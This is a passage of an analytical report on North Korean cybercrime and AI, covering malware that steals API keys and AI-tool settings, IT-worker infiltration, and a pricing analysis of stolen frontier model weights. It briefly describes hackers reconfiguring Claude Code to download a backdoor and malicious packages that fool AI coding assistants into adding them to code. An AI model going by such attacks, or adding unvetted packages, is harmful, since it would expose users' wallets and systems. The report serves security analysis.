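Benamou links this malware to the Lazarus Group only because it resembles earlier North Korean campaigns. The Hacker News reports that in April researchers found another package that resembled OtterCookie. That package fetched code from the same text-storage website as the Rollup malware and used the same five free software libraries to control computers, take screenshots and read the clipboard. This close match strengthens the link, though another group could have copied the design.

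The table shows what each program collected without further instructions from the hackers.

| Malware, 2026 | Wallets | Passwords or keys | AI tool folders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios backdoor, March | No | No | No |
| gemini-ai-checker, March | Yes | Yes | Six tools |
| Package published after the Axios attack | No | Amazon, GitHub and npm | No |
| Mastra program, June | List of extensions only | No | No |
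| Rollup imitation, June | Yes | Yes | Four tools |

Even the programs that look for AI tools collect much else. The Rollup imitation also took spreadsheets, pictures, text files and anything with "bitcoin" or "metamask" (a popular wallet) in its name. Before collecting anything, it checked whether it was running on a cloud service and stopped if it was. One sign it looked for was a setting that holds an Amazon access key. The hackers were probably trying to avoid researchers' test systems, but the check also made the program skip some computers with working cloud keys. Thieves who mainly wanted to sell computing power would be unlikely to skip those computers.

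The hackers may also want AI tools' settings so they can attack more people. In November Google reported that the group behind the Axios attack had accessed cryptocurrency organisations' internal code, according to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code*. The hackers changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so that it downloaded a backdoor.

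Another campaign also used AI tools to reach cryptocurrency, but it involved Claude less directly. The Hacker News reports that in February someone working with Claude Opus added a malicious package to the code of an agent that trades cryptocurrency. The package gave the hackers access to users' wallets. The security firm ReversingLabs, which linked the campaign to North Korea, thinks the hackers' packages fool AI coding assistants more easily than they fool human programmers.

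North Korean hackers probably hold many working AI keys, but there is no public evidence that they sort the keys from everything else they steal.

### IT workers at AI companies

Someone working for North Korea inside an AI company could take files that malware on an outsider's laptop would not reach. There is plenty of evidence that North Korean IT workers apply for jobs at AI companies, less evidence that they get them, and very little that they steal from these companies.

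*North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (Conant and Tilley, 2025) tracks more than 130 identities that North Korean workers and their accomplices used. By mid-2025, they had used these identities to get over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies, or about 50 interviews per identity. Interviews for AI jobs had risen markedly since mid-2023, at both specialist AI companies and companies adding AI to their products.

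Conant and Tilley think the workers were probably just applying wherever there were more jobs. The scheme has since spread to healthcare and sales, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026). Someone trying to steal AI technology would have little reason to apply for a sales job.

Most applications failed. At most 10% of the candidates in the sample reached a follow-up interview, or about 650 if each interview counted separately. Conant and Tilley saw signs that some identities had started work at several organisations, but they don't say how many or whether any were AI companies. They mention data theft and extortion by IT workers in general but don't describe a theft from an AI company.

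38 North goes further, saying that most IT workers only earn money but the state authorises some to steal their employers' intellectual property. It says some of these workers seek jobs in AI, where they learn on the job, steal the company's technology and sometimes demand money for it. According to 38 North, North Korea then uses what they bring back in its own AI programmes. The article also mentions a new RGB unit, Research Center 227, near universities that train hackers and AI specialists.

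This account is hard to check. The article gives no source for its claim that the theft was authorised. Its one detailed case, the worker who used a chatbot to answer interview questions, comes from an unpublished analysis by Michael Barnhart of DTEX. The article doesn't report that any AI company hired the worker or that he stole anything. Even if the account is right, it describes a state that steals AI technology for its own use. The only way it mentions to make money from the technology is extortion.

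US prosecutors have described at least one theft from a company that works on AI. In June 2025 the Justice Department said that participants in a North Korean IT scheme had obtained data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The files included technical data that companies need US government permission to export. The announcement didn't mention model weights or a sale, and the military data may have been worth more to North Korea than any information about AI.

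North Korea can also reach AI companies through their employees. Recorded Future's *PurpleBravo's Targeting of the IT Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes a group that sends out infected coding tests and identifies at least twenty likely victim organisations, some of them in AI. The group's activity overlaps with the IT worker scheme. Hutchins suspects that the hackers in HexagonalRodent, who send similar tests, began as fraudulent IT workers. North Korean IT workers who can't get hired at an AI company may therefore have colleagues who can steal from one of its engineers.

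### Digital goods and stolen data

North Korea's earliest known sales of digital goods were to computer gamers. In August 2011 police in Seoul announced the arrest of five people who had worked with about 30 North Korean programmers in north-eastern China. The programmers wrote software that played popular online games around the clock and collected virtual money and equipment, which their partners sold to South Korean players. The police said the business had made about $6 million in a little under two years, and that the North Koreans had received 55% of it. That comes to roughly $4,600 a month for each programmer.

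Selling API keys would resemble this business, in which the goods were cheap, the games' owners could close the accounts, and South Korean partners dealt with the customers. A relay service, which resells AI access through a pool of accounts, could deal with the customers as those partners did.

Programmers in the Chinese border city of Dandong later found regular customers among criminals. In February 2024 South Korea's intelligence service said a 15-member team working for Office 39, the party's foreign currency branch, had been building illegal gambling websites for South Korean gangs. The team charged about $5,000 for a website and extra for technical support. It also hid malicious code in the sites and tried to sell the stolen personal details of about 1,100 South Koreans.

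A 2017 case shows how little stolen data can earn once its owners start cancelling it. South Korean police said North Korean hackers had infected 63 cash machines and copied the details of about 230,000 bank cards. Accomplices in several countries used the details to withdraw cash and buy things, but took only about 100 million won ($90,000), or about 40 cents a card. South Korea's Financial Security Institute had reported that summer that Andariel, the RGB group that steals defence secrets, was also selling card details on the black market.

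The company that issued an API key can block it, just as a bank can block a card. But thieves with a cloned card must visit a cash machine or a shop, while a relay can use hundreds of keys at once. Hackers could therefore earn more than 40 cents per key if they sold them quickly.

Andariel may also have sold access to a company's network. In October 2024 Unit 42 reported that the group had broken into an organisation some months before criminals infected it with Play, a ransomware program. Both the break-in and the ransomware attack used the same stolen account. Unit 42 couldn't tell whether Andariel had sold the access or taken part in the attack for a share of the ransom. Either would mean that North Korean hackers had found criminal partners and agreed terms with them, much as they would have to with a relay operator.

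### Ransomware and extortion

With ransomware, the thief doesn't have to find a customer, because the victim is the buyer. But North Korea has earned little from it compared with cryptocurrency theft. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 2017, but victims paid only about $140,000. Many of those who paid never got their files back, which soon discouraged others from paying.

Andariel chose its victims more carefully. A 2024 US indictment accuses one of its members, Rim Jong Hyok, of helping to attack American hospitals. A hospital in Kansas paid about $100,000 in 2021 to regain control of its computers. Brokers turned the money into yuan, and someone withdrew it from a cash machine in China near the bridge to North Korea. According to the indictment, the hackers spent ransoms on servers that they used to steal defence secrets.

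North Korean hackers have also threatened to publish stolen data. In 2016 they took the personal details of more than ten million customers of Interpark, a South Korean online shop, and demanded 3 billion won in bitcoin, then worth about $2.7 million. Interpark went to the police and didn't pay.

IT workers have made similar threats after losing their jobs. The security firm Secureworks described one who was hired as a contractor in 2024 and began copying the company's data almost immediately. After the company dismissed him for poor work, it received emails with samples of the data and a demand for a six-figure sum in cryptocurrency. In January 2025 the FBI warned that workers were holding companies' source code to ransom and had published some victims' code.

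The extortion the FBI warned about is the best precedent for a North Korean demanding money from an AI developer, because source code, like model weights, is a file whose value depends on secrecy. But neither the FBI nor Secureworks said how much these workers had earned from it. A dismissed worker also has almost nothing to lose by attempting extortion, since the company has already found him out, while one who still has a well-paid job at an AI company would lose both the wage and the access.

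### Arms sales as a precedent

None of these cases involved a buyer who could pay $100 million. North Korea's experience with such customers comes from decades of selling weapons. It has sold missiles to Iran, Russia, Egypt, Syria and Libya. Its main arms exporter, the 221 General Bureau, has staff who know how to negotiate with foreign armies, deliver goods in secret and accept payment in forms that banks can't block.

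North Korea has not always delivered what other governments paid for. Iraq gave it a $10 million advance for missile technology before the 2003 war, according to David Kay, who led the American search for Iraqi weapons. In late 2002 North Korea told Iraq that it couldn't deliver because the United States was watching too closely. Iraq asked for its money back, and North Korea was still refusing when the war began. A government that was offered a stolen American AI model might fear the same outcome, especially since the United States would be looking for the thief.

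The hackers also may not be able to use the arms trade's contacts. The 221 General Bureau sells state-made weapons, while the RGB's hackers pass what they steal to brokers. The two would need to cooperate to sell stolen weights through those contacts, probably on orders from the leadership. In the known cases, people closer to the hackers sold the stolen data for small sums.

North Korea's record therefore fits selling API keys much better than selling weights. Its operators have sold cheap digital goods through partners, worked with criminals and tried to ransom files, but they are not known to have sold a stolen file to a government.

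### Observations that would settle the question

AI companies and security researchers could use bait to find out what happens to stolen keys. A researcher could put a working API key with a low spending cap on a decoy computer, then run one of the hackers' infected coding tests. The AI company would see every request made with the key. The hackers probably sold the key to a relay if the requests came from many unrelated people, and probably kept it if the requests were all about writing malware or inventing résumés.

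One unused key would prove little, because the hackers may take weeks to sort through what they steal. A few hundred keys, left in different places over several months, would give a much better idea of how often the hackers sell them. The researchers would need to put each key on only one decoy and infect that decoy with only one program. Real victims' computers often have several infections, so if a key from one of them is sold, another thief might have sold it.

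If police seized a relay's records, investigators could also compare its keys with those that developers replaced after the Mastra attack. A match would suggest a connection, but a payment from the relay's operator to a known North Korean address would be much stronger evidence. Hutchins has already traced stolen coins to one such address, and transfers to it from a relay operator would be worth investigating even without a matching key.

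Before anyone could show that North Korea had sold a model's weights, the developer would have to confirm that someone had copied them, and investigators would have to link the break-in to North Korea. Evidence of a later sale might come from a seized chat log, a defector's account or a stolen model that responded to its developer's secret phrase. If a government bought the model and used it only on its own secret systems, the public might not learn of the sale for years.

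## What a buyer would pay for stolen weights

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs for the models it released. A thief couldn't use either figure to price a stolen model, because the thief didn't pay for the training and a buyer has no reason to care what it cost if something nearly as good is available for less.

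A buyer should pay at most what the stolen model is worth beyond the next best choice. If a stolen model would be worth $100 million to a government and a free one $90 million, the government should pay at most $10 million. It would offer less if the file might be fake or the purchase might become public.

Instead of buying stolen weights, a buyer could download the best open-weight model, distill a frontier model, or train a new model itself. The best alternative depends on the buyer.

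### Downloading a free model

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that it scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Someone who stole Fable 5.1's weights on its release day would therefore have had about nine weeks to sell them before buyers could download a model with a similar score for free.

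Raschka puts the gap at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December.

Other measurements give a somewhat longer gap. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, a difference similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A stolen model would therefore gain an intelligence agency more time than it would a company that wanted help with ordinary programming.

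Open-weight models can already do a lot of an intelligence agency's work. In an experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. An agency can do this without buying anything from North Korea, so it would pay only for attacks that a free model can't produce.

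Buyers without enough chips can rent Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

### Distilling a frontier model

Chinese AI companies have a second alternative to buying stolen weights, distillation, which several of them already seem to be using. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had collected nearly 29 million more since April. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech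 giants caught using Claude* later attributed 151 million training queries to Alibaba, which may include the earlier 29 million.

Even at full price, this many answers would cost far less than training a frontier model. In a personal blog post, *So you want to steal a model?*, zeetwii estimated that the 16 million exchanges would cost $3.2 million, assuming 8,000 tokens each at $25 per million tokens. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would raise the cost to between $4 million and $10 million. At those lengths and the same price, Alibaba's 151 million queries would cost $38 million to $94 million.

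The companies probably paid less. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). But the company still has to train a model on the answers.

How much distillation helps is disputed. The three agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development. They allege, for example, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Raschka dates Fable 5's release to around 9 June and Moonshot's announcement of K3 to 16 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot benefited from Fable 5 within about five weeks, probably less time than it would take to negotiate a secret purchase from North Korea.

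Some details in the advisory are doubtful, however. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) argues that Moonshot doesn't depend on distillation, because K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even after American developers had strengthened their defences. This is weak evidence, since Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier. Either way, demand for stolen weights suffers, because Chinese companies have a cheap substitute if distillation works well and even less need for a stolen model if they can keep up without it.

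Chinese companies may also no longer need to learn from closed models. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to act as teachers, and may be easier to distill from because developers can modify them.

Stolen weights would still let a distiller read all of a model's reasoning, the record it makes while working through a task. OpenAI withholds this record from customers because it can help others copy the model's abilities. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation to extract this reasoning from the company's models.

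Buyers of stolen weights would also get the model's real answers. The three agencies want developers to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If that works, distillation will become a poorer substitute for stolen weights, and the weights will be worth more.

### Training a new model

The cost of training a frontier model affects what a buyer would pay for stolen weights only if the buyer would otherwise train one. A Russian intelligence agency that couldn't buy a stolen model wouldn't spend $500 million training its own, and would probably download an open-weight model such as Kimi instead.

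A large AI company might save money on training, but less than OpenAI's spending suggests. OpenAI's $500 million covered the final training runs for several models, and most of the other $4.5 billion went to experiments and other research. Epoch AI notes that a competitor that learns what works from leading developers could get the same results for a fraction of the original cost. DeepSeek quoted a training cost of only $5.6 million, though the American agencies call that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation.

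| Alternative | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Download Kimi K3.1 Pro | Free, apart from hardware | About three months behind the best public model in December 2026 |
| Distill a frontier model | Up to $94 million for the answers, plus training | Some of the model's abilities |
| Train a frontier model | Hundreds of millions of dollars, plus research | A model near the frontier, if the training succeeds |

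### How hardware limits the price

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). American developers keep the sizes of their frontier models secret, but K3 gives a rough idea of what a buyer might have to run. At one byte per parameter, a single running copy would need 2.8 terabytes, the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, or five standard eight-chip servers. Storing the numbers less precisely could reduce that to three servers, but might make the model's answers worse. Each copy also needs memory for the conversations it is working on, as Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* explains.

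A buyer would need similar hardware to run either the stolen model or Kimi, which is free, so the cost of chips isn't a reason to prefer Kimi. But the number of chips a buyer has limits how much a better model is worth to them. A buyer with enough chips to run 100 copies can get roughly 100 times as much extra work from it as a buyer with enough for one. The buyers with the most chips are large AI companies, which are also best able to distill or train their own models.

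### How fast the value falls

A stolen model loses its advantage when a free model catches up. Suppose the advantage shrinks steadily to nothing over three months. If the sale takes one month to arrange, the buyer starts with two-thirds of the original advantage and has two-thirds of the time to use it, so the model is worth 44% of what it was on the day of the theft.

| Lead over free models at the theft | Value left after 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months |
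|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 44% | 11% | 0% |
| 6 months | 69% | 44% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 69% | 56% |

North Korea could lose several months finding a buyer and agreeing on terms. By then, a model that is already on sale might have lost most of its value.

A stolen model's advantage over open-weight models falls in jumps. When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it promised to publish the weights by 4 November. The testing company Artificial Analysis expected the release to cut the gap on its index between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3, according to 佘. A buyer considering a stolen model in late October could have waited less than two weeks and got three-quarters of the improvement for free.

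### What thieves have been paid for other secrets

The best-documented sale of a comparable secret involved zero-day exploits, programs that use flaws unknown to the software's maker. Peter Williams, an executive at the American defence contractor Trenchant, stole at least eight exploit components between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker, Operation Zero. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia reports in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* that the contracts were worth up to $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million.

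Williams received much less than his employer lost. He told the FBI that two of the tools alone had cost Trenchant about $35 million, and prosecutors asked the court to make him repay that amount. Zero Day, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the court set his total restitution at $11.3 million. He had received less than 4% of the loss he estimated and about 12% of the restitution.

The broker seems to have based at least one price on what other sellers would accept. It agreed to pay Williams $2 million for a tool in December 2023, in line with a reward it had advertised that September, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. The broker had no reason to pay much more for a stolen exploit than for one an independent researcher had found.

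The contracts also protected the broker. Williams generally got his first payment only after the broker checked that the code worked, and the rest if it kept working. For one exploit he was to receive $300,000, then two payments of $100,000. A buyer of weights could ask for similar terms. But the model would keep working after better ones appeared, so the buyer might tie the later payments to how long the model stayed ahead of free ones. North Korea would then bear some of the model's loss in value.

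Williams couldn't control what happened to the code he sold. He found that a South Korean broker was using some of it, and US officials say Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one other customer. If buyers expect a secret to spread like this, they will pay less for it.

Public auctions of stolen secrets have gone worse. In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers offered hacking tools apparently taken from the US National Security Agency. It published some as samples, said losing bidders wouldn't get their money back, and promised to release everything if it received a million bitcoin, then worth more than $500 million. By October the auction had attracted less than two bitcoin, or a little over $1,000, and the group called it off.

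The following April the group published a set of tools for free. They included EternalBlue, one of the world's most powerful hacking tools, which North Korea used a month later to help spread its WannaCry ransomware around the world.

Source code hasn't sold much better. In 2021 hackers who had stolen code from the video game company Electronic Arts hoped to get $28 million for it, according to press reports. They found no buyer, failed to extort the company and put the files online. The same year, hackers who had stolen code from another game company, CD Projekt, asked for at least $1 million, or $7 million for an immediate sale. They said they had accepted a private offer, but no one published the price or confirmed that there was a buyer. The company's data was circulating online within months.

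There is no public record of anyone selling the stolen weights of a frontier model. Nobody was paid for the leaks of Llama and Miqu, so they don't show what a buyer would pay. The same is true of the 2022 break-in at NovelAI, a small company whose image-generating models then appeared online as a free download.

These cases may make secrets look harder to sell than they are, because they would not include purchases that governments kept quiet. Even so, they give little support to a price of $100 million or more, since the largest contract with a known price, Williams's, was for $2 million.

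### Three estimates

The value of a stolen model to a buyer can be estimated from four numbers: how much the buyer's AI-assisted work is worth in a year, how much better the stolen model would make that work, how long that advantage would last, and how much the buyer would deduct for the risks of the deal.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Already on sale | Already on sale, wanted for hacking | Unreleased |
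| Buyer | Small agency or large criminal group | Large intelligence agency | Large AI company |
| Value of AI-assisted work per year | $100 million | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Improvement over a free model at first | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Time until a free model catches up | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Value if the lead shrinks steadily | $1.25 million | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Highest price after deducting half for risk | About $0.6 million | $25 million | $500 million |
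| Share of the income from Bybit | 0.05% | 2% | 42% |

The last row compares each price with $1.2 billion, roughly what North Korea would have earned from the Bybit theft if brokers took 20%.

The lead times in the first two columns come from Raschka's figures and the British institute's. The 12 months in the third column assumes the developer would keep the model private for another eight months and free models would catch up four months after its release. The $5 billion is Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and many Chinese companies may spend far less. The other values of the buyers' work, the improvements and the deduction for risk are guesses. Changing any of them would change the price, and doubling the improvement, for example, would double it.

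The prices in the table are the most a buyer should pay. North Korea would probably get less, because the buyer would know that few others could use the model and that the file was losing value every week. If the two sides split the benefit equally, the prices would be halved. North Korea could try to make up the difference by selling the model several times, but ten sales at the low price would still bring in only about $6 million.

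The low estimate is close to what Williams received for individual exploits. The middle estimate is well below Banerjee's $100 million and below the $39 million that North Korea averaged in its smaller cryptocurrency thefts. Stealing weights would be a poor use of a skilled team at either price.

Stealing the weights could be worthwhile at the high estimate of $500 million. If a team had a one-in-four chance of stealing and selling them at that price, its expected income would be $125 million. That is slightly more than the roughly $100 million that one of five equally productive TraderTraitor teams would earn from cryptocurrency in the same five months.

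### A model that nobody else has

An unreleased model is worth more than a released one, partly because nobody can distill a model they can't query. A buyer would also have to wait longer for a free equivalent than the published gaps suggest. Raschka counts from the date a model goes on sale, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The price could be higher still if the model sped up its buyer's own AI research, the exception Banerjee makes. The table assumes the lead shrinks, but a company might use the stolen model to build a better one and stay ahead of free models. The 40% improvement to $5 billion of research a year would be worth $4 billion if it lasted two years without shrinking. After the same deduction for risk, the buyer could pay up to $2 billion, which is more than North Korea earned from Bybit and within the range of what it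 might earn from Binance.

Very few buyers could use a model in this way. A buyer would need thousands of chips and a large research team, and would have to pay for a model that nobody outside the developer had tested thoroughly. A company able to spend $2 billion might also prefer to buy chips and hire researchers legally, and it could keep both after the stolen model was out of date.

### What would narrow the range

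The largest uncertainty is how much more a buyer could do with a frontier model than with a free one. Test scores don't measure this directly, but researchers could by giving similar groups of hackers or AI researchers the same tasks, one group with the best closed model and the other with the best open-weight model. If the difference was only a few percent, even the high estimate would fall below $100 million.

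Developers could also publish when their internal models first reached the scores of the models they later released, which would show how long a buyer of stolen weights might stay ahead. Records from relay services would show what Chinese companies actually paid for the answers used in distillation, which would help estimate its cost.

An advertised price would be the best evidence of what a buyer would pay. Operation Zero's public reward for exploits was a good guide to what it agreed to pay Williams. If a broker offered a reward for the weights of a particular frontier model, and thieves or insiders believed the broker would pay, that figure could replace most of the guesses in the table.
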